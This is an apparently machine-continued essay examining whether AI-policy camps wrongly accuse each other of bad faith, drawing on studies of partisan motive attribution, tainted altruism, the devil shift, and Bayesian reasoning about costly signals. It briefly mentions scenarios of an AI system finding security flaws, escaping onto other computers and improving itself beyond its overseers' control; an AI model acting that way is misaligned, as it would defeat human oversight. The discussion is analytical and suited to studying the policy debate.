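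Another problem is that participants could win the prize without changing their minds, because it went to whoever came closest to the opposing party's description of itself. A Democrat who still thought Republicans were full of hatred, but knew that they see themselves as compassionate, would do best to answer "compassion". Similarly, Sacks could win such a prize by predicting that Amodei would call himself sincere, even if Sacks didn't believe it. The rise in optimism suggests that some participants did change their minds, because the prize didn't reward optimism. But the rise was small, about a quarter of a standard deviation (the usual measure of how widely people's answers spread).

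### The asymmetry eleven years on

The basic pattern has held up. In *The influence of perceived threat on the motive attribution asymmetry bias*, Hughes and Stewart (2025) say they are the first to replicate it. They put nearly the same questions to 635 Democrats and Republicans in December 2018 and to another 641 in 2019, 500 of whom answered again three months later. The effect was large every time. The combination of which party participants were rating (their own or the other) and which motive they were rating explained about 26% of the variation not due to other factors, compared with 23% in the original American study. In the three-month follow-up, it explained 32%.

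Hughes and Stewart did not preregister their studies, meaning they didn't publish an analysis plan before collecting data. That left them more room to choose a favorable analysis, but it is hard to produce an effect this large that way, three times, with such a simple test. They used the prize and the questions about negotiation only once. The evidence that people see opponents as hateful is therefore much stronger than the evidence that this belief stops them from making a deal.

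Hughes and Stewart's new finding is that people who felt more threatened by the other party rated its motives more harshly, but rated their own party's motives no differently. They measured threat with 24 statements, such as that the other party holds too many positions of power. When perceived threat was one standard deviation higher, people's rating of the other party's love minus their rating of its hate was about one point lower. Feeling threatened also predicted harsh ratings three months later, but Hughes and Stewart only measured threat and didn't change it, so they can't say that it causes suspicion. If it does, suspicion should be unusually high in the AI dispute, because many safety advocates think their opponents' policy could kill everyone and many accelerationists think delay causes deaths.

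### Disagreement and selfishness

People in the AI dispute more often accuse their opponents of having something to gain than of simply hating them. Glenn Reeder, a social psychologist, and his co-authors examined something closer to this charge in *On Attributing Negative Motives to Others Who Disagree With Our Opinions* (2005), four studies that began with the Iraq war. People who opposed the war attributed more selfish motives than its supporters did, according to the abstract, which Bakadesuyo's *Are people who disagree with you inherently evil?* reprints. The third study found a similar gap when respondents rated the motives of ordinary citizens, and the fourth extended the finding to other issues, including abortion and gay marriage.

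Reeder's explanation was that "we are really bad about putting ourselves in other people's places" (quoted from press coverage by Stanford CIS, 2007). But when supporters and opponents of a war disagree about a government's motives, that doesn't show which group is wrong. If the government did go to war for selfish reasons, the opponents judged it correctly and the supporters were naive. The finding about ordinary citizens is stronger evidence of misjudgment, because most of them had little to gain from the war.

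The fourth study also found this tendency mostly in people who were highly involved in the issue. People who argue about AI for a living are highly involved, so they may be more suspicious of their opponents' motives than the average voter is. However, the survey counted people as involved if they cared a lot about abortion, even if they didn't work on abortion law or know people on the other side.

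People also overestimate how selfish others are when there is no dispute between them. Miller and Ratner argued this in 1998 by comparing people's guesses about others with what those others said for themselves. *Self-interest Is Overestimated* (Lyu, Ho and colleagues, 2021) repeated two of their studies in a preregistered replication with 800 Americans and 799 people recruited in Britain. In the first study, participants overestimated how much payment would affect other people's willingness to give blood, by a little under 0.6 standard deviations in both countries. In the second, they overestimated how far smokers and non-smokers would differ in the smoking rules they favoured, by 0.75 standard deviations in one country and 0.84 in the other.

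Unlike the work on love and hate, these studies can show how accurate people's guesses are, because Lyu and colleagues could check each guess against real answers. The check is a little less reliable for blood donation, since people may promise to give blood without payment and then not do it. It is more reliable for smoking, where the question asked for an opinion. Miller later argued that people learn from a popular theory of human nature, which passes for science, to expect selfishness. *Understanding the norm of self-interest* (Ylikoski, 2022) discusses this idea.

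The finding is evidence against the most common accusation in the AI dispute, that the labs' warnings are about money. Observers who apply their usual assumptions about self-interest will probably give the profit motive too much weight. The size of this error is unknown, because a small payment for blood is a poor guide to how billions of dollars in shares affect someone's judgement.

Some of this cynicism may come from a more general habit. In an experiment for *The Worst-Motive Fallacy*, a paper in *Psychological Science*, 323 participants read stories about characters who had several motives. Participants expected the characters to act on their worst motive, and to behave worse than the participants themselves would want to. The stories did not involve parties or opponents. Someone who distrusts an AI lab's warnings may therefore just be treating the lab as people treat most actors with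 mixed motives.

People also attribute their opponents' views to low intelligence, not only to bad faith. *Democrats and Republicans see each other as “more stupid than evil”* (Dolan, 2022) reports research in which partisans disparaged their opponents' intelligence more than their morality. This leaves negotiators some room, since it is still worth explaining a bill to someone you think has misunderstood it.

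### Doing good at a profit

A frontier lab that warns of catastrophe while selling AI invites more suspicion than a lab that sells AI without such worries. In *Tainted Altruism*, Newman and Cain (2014) found a similar pattern in four experiments. In the first, 162 adults read about a man who volunteers at a woman's workplace because he wants to go out with her. Some read that she worked at a homeless shelter, others at a coffee shop. He does a good job in both versions. Participants rated his morality at 4.75 out of 9 when he helped the homeless and 5.62 when he helped sell coffee. A third group read both versions and rated him about the same in each, so the harsher judgment depends on seeing the charitable case alone.

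This suspicion also affected choices about money. Newman and Cain asked 93 people to imagine running either a charity or a corporation and to choose someone to raise funds for it. One fundraiser took 5% of the proceeds, and the other charged a flat $10,000 but raised less. People who imagined running a charity would give up $173,470 on average to avoid the fundraiser who profited more, while those running a corporation would give up $59,090. Reactive devaluation, or rating a proposal lower because an opponent made it, can also lead people to turn down gains, but the fundraisers in this study weren't opponents.

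Newman and Cain think the explanation lies in the comparisons people make. In their third experiment, a shop owner either gives millions to charity to improve his firm's reputation or spends the same sum on advertising for the same reason. Participants thought slightly less of the donor than of the advertiser (5.70 against 6.34). When reminded that the donor could have bought advertising instead, they rated him at 6.53. Reminding them that the advertiser could have given to charity lowered his rating to 5.49. Without a reminder, people seem to compare the donor with someone who gives without expecting anything in return, but don't seem to compare the advertiser with anyone.

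The fourth experiment is the closest to the labs' position, because participants had to work out the motive for themselves. It used a real campaign in which the clothing company Gap gave half the profits from certain products to fight disease. People who read only about the donation rated the company's morality at 7.12. People who were also told that Gap kept the other half rated it at 5.93, about the same as people who had read nothing about the campaign (5.86). However, those told about the profit liked and trusted Gap less than those who had read nothing about the campaign.

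In *The tainted altruism effect* (2022), Alcala, Johnson and colleagues ran preregistered repeats of the second and third experiments with 501 Americans, chosen to resemble the population in age, sex and ethnicity. The penalty was larger than in the original. The shop owner scored 5.28 for the donation and 6.76 for the advertising, and the reminders reversed the order again. Participants also rated him more deceptive as a donor (5.06) than as an advertiser (3.36), although the story gave him the same commercial motive both times. The fundraising result held too, and the lower moral rating remained when the analysis included the 30% of participants excluded for failing a check or choosing inconsistently.

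*Social Rewards Protection Theory* (Hafenbrädl, 2026) builds on the finding that the donor seemed deceptive. Its theory is that people reserve praise, trust and status for good deeds that involve sacrifice, and treat anyone who claims these rewards with less sacrifice as a kind of cheat. If so, a person who admits to the selfish motive should escape the penalty. Hafenbrädl tested this with 798 Americans, using the story of the volunteer. In the original version, the man again scored lower at the shelter than at the coffee shop (4.63 against 5.33). When he told the woman at the start that he was only there because he wanted to date her, the scores were nearly the same (5.07 and 5.09).

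Another of Hafenbrädl's experiments, with 601 participants, was about a beach resort owner who only cares about money and cleans up a polluted beach because his guests demand it. Participants rated him lower if he used the clean-up in his advertising (6.53) than if hardly anyone knew about it (6.98). An owner who had only renovated his kitchen scored 7.15.

The effect depends on the comparison. In an earlier version of the resort story, with 215 participants, the owner who advertised his clean-up still scored higher than one who had built a private road (6.68 against 6.09), and the penalty appeared only after Hafenbrädl controlled for how much good each had done. So people do not always think worse of mixed motives than of plain self-interest, but they more reliably mark down someone who seems to want credit for an act that was also profitable.

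The theory implies that an AI lab would attract less suspicion by stating its commercial interest in a rule than by talking only about safety. Nobody has tested this with an AI company. The theory also concerns a general audience, and a rival's adviser might use the admission against the lab.

### What people think the other side thinks of them

Some suspicion starts with a mistaken meta-perception, which is a belief about what the other side thinks of one's own side. Suppose a party changes an electoral rule, and its opponents rate their dislike of the change at 60 out of 100. If the party's supporters guess 85, they will expect more anger than there is. When the opponents then vote against the party's next bill for ordinary reasons, the supporters can easily mistake the vote for spite.

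Lees and Cikara (2020), in *Inaccurate group meta-perceptions drive negative out-group attributions in competitive contexts*, ran seven experiments and a survey with 4,282 people in all. Participants consistently overestimated how negatively the other group saw their group's actions when the groups were competing, but not when they were cooperating. In American politics, people who overestimated more were also more likely to believe that the other party was deliberately obstructing theirs. When Lees and Cikara told participants how the other group actually saw those actions, the participants became less suspicious, and those whose estimates had been least accurate changed most.

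Ruggeri and co-authors (2021), in *The general fault in our fault lines*, repeated two of the experiments with 10,207 people in 26 countries, using a political or social division that mattered in each country. Both the overestimate and the benefit of correcting it appeared broadly across countries. This is the most widely tested of the findings about opponents' motives described here.

Deliberate obstruction is also the motive closest to what the AI camps mean by bad faith. Someone who obstructs on purpose opposes a measure because of who proposed it, whatever reasons he gives. Parker Thayer's suspicion that the alarm over Coxon's resignation was a way of helping Democrats is a charge of the same kind. Lees and Cikara could compare guesses about the other side's feelings with the feelings that side reported, but they had no independent measure of whether either party was being obstructive,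 and parties sometimes are.

### From suspicion to dislike

Affective polarization, or dislike of the other side, is easier to measure than motives. The most common tool is the feeling thermometer, on which people rate a group from 0 (very cold) to 100 (very warm). Hughes and Stewart cite Abramowitz and Webster's analysis of the American National Election Study, a long-running survey. Between 1988 and 2016, average warmth towards one's own party fell from the mid-70s to the mid-60s, while warmth towards the other party fell further, from the mid-40s to the low 20s.

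A feeling thermometer rating leaves unclear whom the respondent is judging. Someone who rates Republicans at 20 may be thinking of the president rather than their neighbours. Giving a low rating also has no consequences for the respondent.

Researchers use trust games to test whether people expect political opponents to treat them fairly. The first player receives, say, $10 and may pass any part of it to a stranger. The experimenter triples the amount passed, and the stranger decides how much to send back. If the first player passes on all $10 and the stranger returns half of the $30, both end up with $15. A player who expects nothing back keeps the $10, and both are worse off. Researchers tell the first player which party the stranger supports and see whether the amount passed changes. Iyengar and Westwood used this method in *Fear and Loathing across Party Lines* (2015) and found that Americans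 were more generous to supporters of their own party. They also ran a game in which the stranger can send nothing back, because a player might give less to an opponent out of dislike rather than distrust.

People plausibly come to dislike opponents whose motives they judge to be bad. A voter who disagrees with a neighbour about immigration has no particular reason to dislike him unless she decides that he holds his view out of contempt for people like her. If voters made that inference about many neighbours on many issues, a policy dispute would turn into hostility between groups.

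The studies of motives don't establish that suspicion of a group's motives causes dislike of the group. Neither Waytz and colleagues nor Hughes and Stewart used feeling thermometers to measure dislike. People who already dislike a group may also choose the worst explanation for what it does, and most likely the effect runs both ways. When Waytz and colleagues asked how far dislike of "people in your political party" motivated the other side, they were partly measuring a meta-perception, that is, how much people think the other side dislikes them. Some of the connection between suspicion, dislike and mistaken ideas of being disliked may therefore come from asking similar questions.

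### What the experiments left out

None of these studies examined policy elites. The Israelis who said they were unwilling to negotiate were answering a telephone survey and would not be asked to negotiate. A Senate aide or a lab's head of policy meets opponents repeatedly and can learn about them, but may also have a professional reason to accuse them of bad faith.

None of the studies concerned a technical dispute. Participants judged motives in arguments over party loyalty, war, abortion and smoking rules, which depend largely on values. The AI camps also disagree about values, but much of their dispute is over how likely AI is to escape human control. It is unclear whether people are more or less ready to suspect an opponent's motives when they disagree about a forecast.

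The most serious gap for judging accusations is that no study asked participants to detect a hidden motive that was really there. Newman and Cain's volunteer had one, but they told participants what it was. To test detection, researchers could secretly pay half of a group of speakers to defend a policy, let the others argue for what they believed, and ask listeners to identify the paid speakers. They could then count how many honest speakers the listeners accused and how many paid ones they missed. Without such counts, the research can show that people are quick to suspect opponents but not how often they are wrong.

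Waytz and colleagues also asked a different question from the one that divides the AI camps. They contrasted love with hate, whereas Sacks's charge of regulatory capture and the suspicion that somebody paid influencers to oppose a chip bill are about whether opponents are sincere or greedy. Either motive can be present without the other. A lobbyist may be devoted to his colleagues, bear his opponents no ill will and still give senators reasons that he doesn't believe, while a campaigner who detests the AI industry may believe everything she says. Love in these studies meant warmth towards the party's own members, so a high score doesn't show that the party believes in its policies.

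Trump's talk of a "sick conspiracy" to sabotage America and the word "blasphemous" for the AI industry resemble the hatred that partisans see in each other. The charge of greed is closer to the research on blood donors and tainted altruism, but participants in those studies were not judging opponents. Only Reeder and his co-authors asked people how selfish the motives were of those they disagreed with.

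## Do the findings apply to the people in the AI dispute?

The experiments on motives did not include people who make policy for a living. Since the 1980s, political scientists have studied how such people see each other in disputes over land, energy, pensions and climate. Applying their findings to the AI camps is still an inference, but a smaller one than applying results from Israelis interviewed by telephone or volunteers who read about a shopkeeper.

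### Opponents as devils

In a 1987 study of a fight over land use around Lake Tahoe, Sabatier, Hunter and McLaughlin named the *devil shift*, the tendency of people in a policy dispute to see opponents as more malicious and more powerful than they are. Fischer, Ingold and colleagues set out the reasoning behind it in *Dealing with bad guys* (2015). People remember defeats more vividly than victories, and most participants in politics lose more often than they win, so they come to overrate whoever beat them. Leaders also have a reason to exaggerate their opponents' power, because a strong enemy helps hold their own side together. People see opponents as malicious because they find it hard to think well of both themselves and those who oppose them.

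The people at Lake Tahoe wrongly questioned whether their opponents had good motives and behaved reasonably. The results on power were mixed, and later studies have mostly found the same pattern.

Testing the idea requires a measure of how powerful or hostile an organisation really is. Fischer and colleagues built one from 212 interviews about the nine most important Swiss policy decisions of 2001 to 2006. The interviewees represented parties, interest groups, public agencies and other organisations, and 142 of them belonged to a coalition that faced rivals.

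To measure perceived power, the researchers had interviewees name the organisations that had been very influential. They then subtracted the share of all interviewees who named an organisation from the share of its opponents who did. In a pension reform, 87% of all interviewees and all of the party's left-wing opponents named the Radical Democratic Party, so the opponents overrated it by 13 points.

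Fischer and colleagues measured how far opponents exaggerate their disagreement, which is milder than malice. They asked organisations which others held views that diverged from their own, and compared the answers with how differently the two sides rated their satisfaction with the outcome. On a scale from 0 to 1, the left's perceived distance from the Radical Democrats was 0.89, but the distance in satisfaction was only 0.45.

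On average, opponents did not overrate each other's power in any of the nine decisions, and they underrated it in three. They exaggerated their disagreement in seven, by 0.21 to 0.40. In the other two, a law on immigration and an agreement to join Europe's passport-free zone, the exaggeration was too small to distinguish from chance.

The true exaggeration is probably smaller than these figures suggest. Fischer and colleagues used the same question about diverging views to sort organisations into coalitions, so opponents were bound to score high on it. Satisfaction is also a poor measure of belief. A safety group that found a federal AI law far too weak and an investor who found it far too strict could both answer "not satisfied at all", and the method would count them as agreeing. Exaggerating a disagreement is also different from accusing someone of bad faith, since Sacks could overestimate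 how strict a law Amodei wants and still think him sincere.

In *Mutual and Self Perceptions of Opposing Advocacy Coalitions*, Vogeler and Bandelow (2018) studied how the two sides in the dispute over Stuttgart 21, a large German railway project, saw each other's motives and actions. The best predictor of how badly people misperceived the other side was how radical their own beliefs about the project were. If AI is similar, suspicion should be worst between people who want superintelligence banned and people who want no new rules at all. It should be milder among those who would accept some compulsory testing, who are also the people most likely to negotiate a bill.

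### When the effect is weak

Opponents in Switzerland exaggerated their disagreement most with powerful organisations, and more with parties and interest groups than with government bodies. They also exaggerated it more in the five decisions on economic and social policy, where the same coalitions had opposed each other for decades, than in newer disputes such as the one over immigration.

These results have mixed implications for the AI dispute. The camps are young, which should make suspicion weaker, but the best-known participants are rich companies and campaign groups, the kind of organisation that Swiss opponents misjudged most. Switzerland's political system rewards compromise, and Fischer and colleagues expect a stronger effect in countries with more competitive systems.

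The Swiss study suggests that government bodies, which take more moderate positions, can mediate between coalitions. That advice fits Washington poorly, because some of the officials responsible for AI have been among the fiercest participants in the dispute. Sacks was the White House's AI czar when he accused Anthropic of regulatory capture. Career staff at a technical agency might be better mediators, but nobody in the Swiss study resembles them closely enough to be sure.

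Opportunities to take a dispute elsewhere also matter. Political scientists call this venue shopping, as when a group that loses in a legislature turns to the courts. Fischer and colleagues measured these opportunities roughly, by the share of outside organisations that took part in the early stages of a decision. Opponents overrated each other's power more where that share was higher. They also describe a study by Leach and Sabatier in which participants in local partnerships managing rivers and streams in California and Washington trusted each other less when they had other venues to turn to.

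Venue shopping is common in American AI policy. Anthropic backed a California law because Congress had not acted, while the White House tried to stop states from legislating. Each side can therefore lose in one venue to opponents who seem weak in another, and may conclude that those opponents have hidden influence.

Low average scores for overrated power may also be misleading. Gronow, Satoh and Ylä-Anttila point out in *The Devil Shift and Brokerage Roles* that people inflate the influence of their own allies too, an error known as the angel shift, and that the two errors can cancel out. They measured both among the main organisations in climate policy in Finland, Sweden, Germany and Japan. In all four countries, organisations overrated opponents who had links to other opponents that the organisations had no contact with. A safety campaigner who knows one White House adviser, but none of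 the investors the adviser talks to, is in that position. The finding concerns how organisations judge their opponents' influence, not their motives.

Such gaps in contact are probably common. A study of climate policy in 11 countries, *Shared Positions on Divisive Beliefs Explain Interorganizational Collaboration* (Karimo, Wagner and colleagues, 2022), found that organisations tend to work with those that take the same side on divisive questions.

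The devil shift can also fade. Fischer and colleagues describe a follow-up in which Weible and others compared surveys of the Lake Tahoe participants from 1984, 1990 and 2004 and found that fewer of them showed it over time. Opponents had negotiated a new plan for the area in 1987, and policymaking there became more cooperative. The surveys covered only one dispute, so they can't establish that the plan caused the change. But the opponents agreed on the plan after years of bitter conflict, which suggests that a deal may be possible before suspicion falls.

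### What AI experts argue about

The research on policy disputes doesn't settle whether the AI camps disagree about anything that would make suspicion reasonable. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) examines the camps' arguments directly, using 491 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast released between April 2018 and March 2026. The podcast consists of long interviews in which scientists, executives and writers often discuss AI.

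Two language models separately summarised what each guest said about AI's risks and effects, and broke it into conclusions and supporting premises. A third compared their work and made the final choice. The models sorted premises into five types: facts about the past or present, forecasts, claims about cause and effect, definitions and value judgements.

Koçak and colleagues then paired every optimistic conclusion about existential risk with every pessimistic one from a different guest, which gave 9,182 pairs. The models classified 82% of the pairs as contradictory and searched for the premises responsible. They marked a disagreement as a root if settling the others would not remove it. The table compares how often guests used each type of premise with how often it was at the root of a disagreement.

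| Type of premise | Share of premises | Share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Cause and effect | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecast | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Fact | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Value judgement | 16.6% | 11.1% |
| Definition | 5.5% | 4.0% |

About two thirds of the root disagreements were about forecasts and causes. For example, the AI researcher Yann LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy both consider human extinction unacceptable. But LeCun expects AI to improve gradually, which would let developers add safeguards at each step and use good systems against rogue ones. Yampolskiy thinks a superintelligent system could change itself in ways that defeat any safety guarantee, and that humanity would get no second chance.

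Marc Andreessen and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a leading safety advocate, disagree about what counts as evidence. Andreessen argued that predictions of extinction can't be tested, and that they contradict themselves because they involve a machine able to destroy the world but easily derailed by a bug. Yudkowsky described specific steps by which a system could find security flaws, escape onto other computers and improve itself there. In his 2023 essay, Andreessen had treated the same complaint about testability as a reason to question his opponents' motives.

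The root disagreements were different in other AI debates. In the debate about jobs, nearly half of them were about forecasts. In the debate about AI companions, about 30% were about value judgements, though that debate was too small for firm conclusions. The claim that AI experts mostly share values is therefore best supported in the debate about existential risk.

The study can't show how many arguments concern opponents' motives, because none of its five types covers motives. If a guest said that Anthropic warned of disaster only to hamper its rivals, the models could have recorded that as a factual claim, or dropped it as irrelevant to AI's risks. The models assigned 138 conclusions to the nearest topic, the concentration of corporate and state power, and 101 of them were pessimistic. Those are mostly worries about what powerful people would do with AI, and someone can have them without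 thinking anybody is lying.

A podcast is also a poor place to look for accusations. Guests talk to a courteous host for hours, and the models paired people who may never have spoken to each other. Andreessen argued about testability in an interview but wrote of "murder" in a manifesto. Two doctoral students checked the first stage and accepted 196 of 200 chains of reasoning without reservation, but they did not check the later comparisons between guests. In just 74% of cases on existential risk, the first two models had both found the conflict that the third settled on.

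Arguments also can't prove sincerity. A lobbyist who privately thought licences were useless could still tell an interviewer that licences prevent disaster, and the models would record a causal claim. The study found that guests from industry were less likely than academics to be pessimistic. A suspicious reader will attribute this to their salaries, but it may also be because people who think AI is dangerous avoid jobs in the industry.

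The study does offer an explanation for the dispute that doesn't involve bad faith. Two people who expect different things from the same technology will want different laws, even if both are honest and want humanity to survive. Anyone who claims that an opponent's stated reasons are false should explain why different expectations aren't enough to account for the disagreement.

Shared values may do little to create trust, however. The German wildlife institute Leibniz-IZW (2020) reported a survey of 537 people involved in disputes over wind turbines that kill bats. They came from six groups, including the wind industry, conservation authorities and environmental organisations. All six groups valued the sustainable use of nature but had little trust in each other. The AI camps could easily be in the same position. Getting opponents to talk may not change their forecasts either, since Koçak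 and colleagues note that an earlier project brought opposing AI experts together for months and produced little convergence.

### Is AI becoming a party quarrel?

Experiments on Democrats and Republicans would apply more directly to the AI dispute if its camps matched the parties. In September 2026 the camps did not match the parties among politicians, but politicians' views are an imperfect guide to voters' views.

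Voters' behaviour is hard to interpret too. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, reported that opposition to data centres influenced important races in November. But someone can vote against a data centre because it would be noisy or raise power bills, without having any view on superintelligence or disliking the people building it.

Polls about policy alone can't settle this, because they don't measure dislike. To find affective polarization, pollsters would need to ask respondents to rate, on a feeling thermometer, people who want AI slowed and people who want it built faster. Pollsters would also need to ask about party and about trust in technology generally, because a dislike of "tech billionaires" may be older than any opinion about AI.

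Some participants are trying to make the AI dispute more partisan, as Trump did when he accused Democrats of stoking the panic over AI. Koçak and colleagues warn that disagreements over forecasts could harden into conflicts of identity and value. That would be a loss, because new evidence can change people's forecasts more easily than their loyalties. It would also make the experiments on partisans more applicable to the AI dispute.

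### How much carries over

People in the AI camps probably think worse of their opponents than they should. Studies of ordinary citizens in many countries and of policy professionals in the United States, Germany and Switzerland found some version of this error. The AI dispute also has the high stakes and committed participants that usually accompany this error.

It is reasonable to expect the most extreme members to be the most suspicious and the most powerful organisations to attract the most suspicion, but this is less certain because the evidence for each pattern comes mainly from one study. The Swiss result also concerns exaggerated disagreement, not accusations of dishonesty.

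The claim that each camp overrates the other's power has weak support, since Swiss professionals were, on average, fairly accurate in judging who had influence. Sacks may be overrating his opponents when he speaks of a "Doomer Industrial Complex". But safety groups do have wealthy donors and the AI industry does have allies in the White House, so each side's claims about the other's power are partly true.

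The studies of professionals, like the experiments, can't show how often accusations of bad faith are wrong. They compare what people believe about opponents with what others believe or with what opponents report, so they could not detect an organisation that lied consistently to everyone, including the researchers.

### A survey that could settle it

A better test would survey the people who make and contest AI policy. The sample should include policy staff at the frontier labs, safety groups, accelerationist investors and their campaign groups, critics of AI's present harms, congressional aides and agency officials. They could be chosen the way Fischer and colleagues chose their sample, by listing organisations that took part in official proceedings, adding others that were important in national politics, and asking insiders whether anyone powerful was missing. The German wind survey suggests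 that several hundred such people might answer.

Respondents would first give their own views, including the probability they assign to an AI catastrophe and whether they would accept specific provisions, such as federal testing in exchange for preemption. They would then guess how each of the other camps had answered. Comparing the guesses with the answers would show how much respondents exaggerate disagreement, without using satisfaction as a proxy. Respondents would also estimate what share of each camp privately doubts the reasons its organisation gives, which would turn the accusation of bad faith into a claim that someone could check.

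Accusations of bad faith are hard to check because few people will admit to it. Researchers who study embarrassing behaviour sometimes use a list experiment. Half of the respondents, chosen at random, see four harmless statements, such as "I have worked for a government", and report how many are true of them, but not which ones. The other half do the same with those four plus a fifth: "I privately doubt the main reason my organisation gives for its position on AI." If the first half report 1.9 on average and the second half 2.1, about 20% of respondents hold such doubts.

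With 537 respondents, and answers that typically vary by about one statement, the 20% would have a margin of error of roughly 17 percentage points either way. Estimates for a single camp would be less precise. The survey could therefore detect widespread insincerity, but would miss a few dishonest people in an honest organisation.

The experiment could still settle a good deal. Suppose accelerationists guessed that 60% of the labs' policy staff doubted their own warnings, and the experiment found that about 10% did. Most of the suspicion would then be mistaken. If the two figures were close, the suspicion would have some basis.

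A second round could test whether the suspicion affects bargaining. The researchers would show half of the respondents the other camp's real answers, then ask everyone again whether they would accept the trade. If those who saw the answers became more willing to accept, mistaken beliefs about the other side were part of the obstacle. If they became less suspicious but still refused, they probably objected to the terms.

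Some respondents would answer strategically, particularly if they expected the press to report the results, and the most prominent accusers might refuse to take part. The survey would also describe only groups, so it couldn't establish whether any individual, such as Amodei or Sacks, means what he says.

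## When is an accusation of bad faith justified?

Most accusations of bad faith concern particular people, whose sincerity nobody can measure directly. An accuser has to infer it from what the person says and does and from their incentives, but accusers in the AI dispute often consider only the incentives.

### Truth, belief and profit

Accusers tend to conflate whether a claim is true, whether the speaker believes it, and whether the speaker profits from it. A dentist who recommends a filling will earn money from it, but she may still believe that the tooth needs one, and her belief doesn't affect whether the tooth is decayed. Likewise, the price of Anthropic's shares has no bearing on whether a future model could escape its overseers. That danger might be real even if an executive who warned about it privately thought it was nonsense.

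Profit can still be evidence, and it matters most when listeners have to take the speaker's word. A patient who can't read an X-ray has good reason to ask a second dentist who won't be paid for the work. Outsiders are in the same position when a lab describes the abilities of a model it has not released. But anyone can assess Amodei's argument that competition leads firms to cut corners on safety. Money can also bias an honest person's judgement, so a sincere belief deserves less weight when the speaker gains from it.

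The details of a proposal can reveal more about a speaker's motives than the speaker's finances do. *Against AI regulatory capture* (The Alpena News, 2026) notes that the Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated American airlines, approved no new trunk carriers (major long-distance airlines) in 40 years. An airline executive may have sincerely believed that limits on entry kept service dependable, but keeping out every new trunk carrier protected the existing airlines far more than that reason required. An AI safety rule deserves the same suspicion if it burdens small firms whose models pose little danger.

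### What an act reveals

Sincere and insincere people often say the same things, so a statement is weak evidence of sincerity. A *costly signal* is stronger evidence because it requires a sacrifice that a sincere person is much more likely to make than an insincere one.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, shows how much the expense matters. Let p be an observer's initial probability that a speaker is sincere, and let s and i be the probabilities that a sincere and an insincere speaker, respectively, would take a given action. After the speaker takes it, the observer's probability that the speaker is sincere becomes p × s ÷ (p × s + (1 − p) × i).

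Suppose that half of 200 senior people at AI labs sincerely believe in the danger. All the figures here are illustrative, since nobody has measured them. If 90% of the sincere people and 80% of the insincere ones warn the public, 90 of the 170 people who give warnings are sincere, so a warning raises the probability that the speaker is sincere only from 50% to 53%. If 30% of the sincere people and 3% of the insincere ones give up a fortune over the issue, 30 of the 33 who do so are sincere, so giving up a fortune raises the probability to 91%.

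Most of the sincere people in this example keep their money, so keeping it is only weak evidence of insincerity. It lowers the probability that someone is sincere from 50% to 42%.

A resignation is weaker evidence of sincerity if the person loses little by it. Karpf (2026), in *The A.I. Industry will never rein itself in*, doubts that Jacob Coxon lost much by leaving Anthropic, because another well-paid job in AI safety would probably follow. If such prospects raised the share of insincere people who would resign from 3% to 15%, a resignation would raise the probability that the person is sincere to only 67%.

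Some people hold theories of bad faith that no evidence could change. If a lab warns of danger, they call it hype, and if an employee resigns in protest, they call it a psy op. They consider every act equally likely from sincere and insincere people, so s and i are always equal and the probability stays at 50%. Andreessen complained that safety advocates could not say what evidence would prove them wrong. People who accuse those advocates of bad faith should be able to say what evidence would prove the accusation wrong.

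An accusation is justified when the evidence would be surprising if the speaker were sincere. A private message in which an executive ridicules the danger he describes to senators would qualify. So would a speaker reversing his position as soon as he reversed his investments. Owning shares in an AI company would not qualify, because sincere executives own them too.

### Is AI safety a corporate plot?

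In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026), Scott Alexander, a blogger who takes the risk of extinction seriously, replies to people who think the labs' warnings are a trick. He describes several versions of their theory. Some critics think the warnings are advertising, since an AI powerful enough to kill everyone would also be able to do useful work for a company. Others think the labs want to distract people from present harms such as plagiarism. The most popular version is that the labs want regulatory capture.

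Alexander calls all of these stories clearly false. He argues that independent experts share the worry, that lab leaders voiced it before they had companies, and that such a plot would make no business sense.

His evidence on independent experts begins with a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at large AI conferences, most of them academics with no company affiliation. Over half put the chance that AI would cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent loss of control over the future, at 10% or more. About 72% wanted safety research to get higher priority. People who worry about AI may be more likely to answer such a survey, and skill at building AI doesn't make anyone a good forecaster. But neither objection supports the plot theory, because most of these researchers have no lab to promote.

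Alexander also cites Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the three scientists who shared the 2018 Turing Award for deep learning, the method behind current AI. Both began campaigning publicly in 2023. Alexander says that neither was affiliated with a major AI company, though Hinton worked at Google until that year. The third winner, Yann LeCun, isn't worried, and Alexander adds pointedly that he runs an AI company worth $3 billion. By the standard Alexander applies to Amodei, running that company only gives LeCun a conflict of interest.

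Several of his examples come from people who left the labs. Daniel Kokotajlo quit OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to criticise the company, although refusing could have cost him $2 million in shares. Coxon probably gave up millions. Risking or giving up that much money should count as strong evidence of good faith, even if Karpf is right that such people find new jobs easily.

If the labs had manufactured the alarm about AI, it should be strongest among people on their payroll. Alexander thinks insiders are no more likely to raise it than outsiders or people who have left the labs. The podcast study by Koçak and her colleagues fits his view, since guests from industry were less likely than academics to be pessimistic about AI.

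Alexander's best evidence on timing concerns Amodei. In October 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed and when Amodei didn't work in technology, he was debating with Eliezer Yudkowsky and others how to prevent superintelligence from destroying humanity. In July 2017, as an ordinary employee of OpenAI, he told the podcast *80,000 Hours* that he feared an arms race between developers and hoped they could be made to cooperate. His September 2026 proposal for common safety standards and limits on speed is recognisably the same idea, so he can't have invented it to protect a company he founded four years after the interview.

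A person's early record is evidence of their own good faith, but not of their colleagues'. Alexander retells a *New Yorker* story in which Page Hedley, OpenAI's policy and ethics adviser, presented a plan in 2017 for a coalition of labs that would prevent a race. Hedley recalled that Greg Brockman, the company's president, kept returning to "So how do we raise more money? How do we win?" The story relies on Hedley's memory, but it suggests that the leaders of a single lab can have quite different motives. The question of whether "the labs" are sincere may therefore have no single answer.

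The argument from business sense is the weakest of the three. A company that only wanted to sell software would have little reason to tell senators that its next product might kill them. Regulatory capture would also be a poor way to beat the labs' main competitors, because Google and Meta can afford the compliance costs and Chinese firms are beyond the reach of American law. But Karpf cites the financial columnist Matt Levine, who regards Sam Altman's talk of a technology powerful enough to end the world as a very good sales pitch. The warnings may also do the labs little financial harm if the remedies they propose are mild. Legum (2026), in *Is AI safety a smokescreen?*, calls Amodei's proposals "relatively toothless". Companies also sometimes follow foolish strategies, so showing that a plot would be foolish doesn't rule it out.

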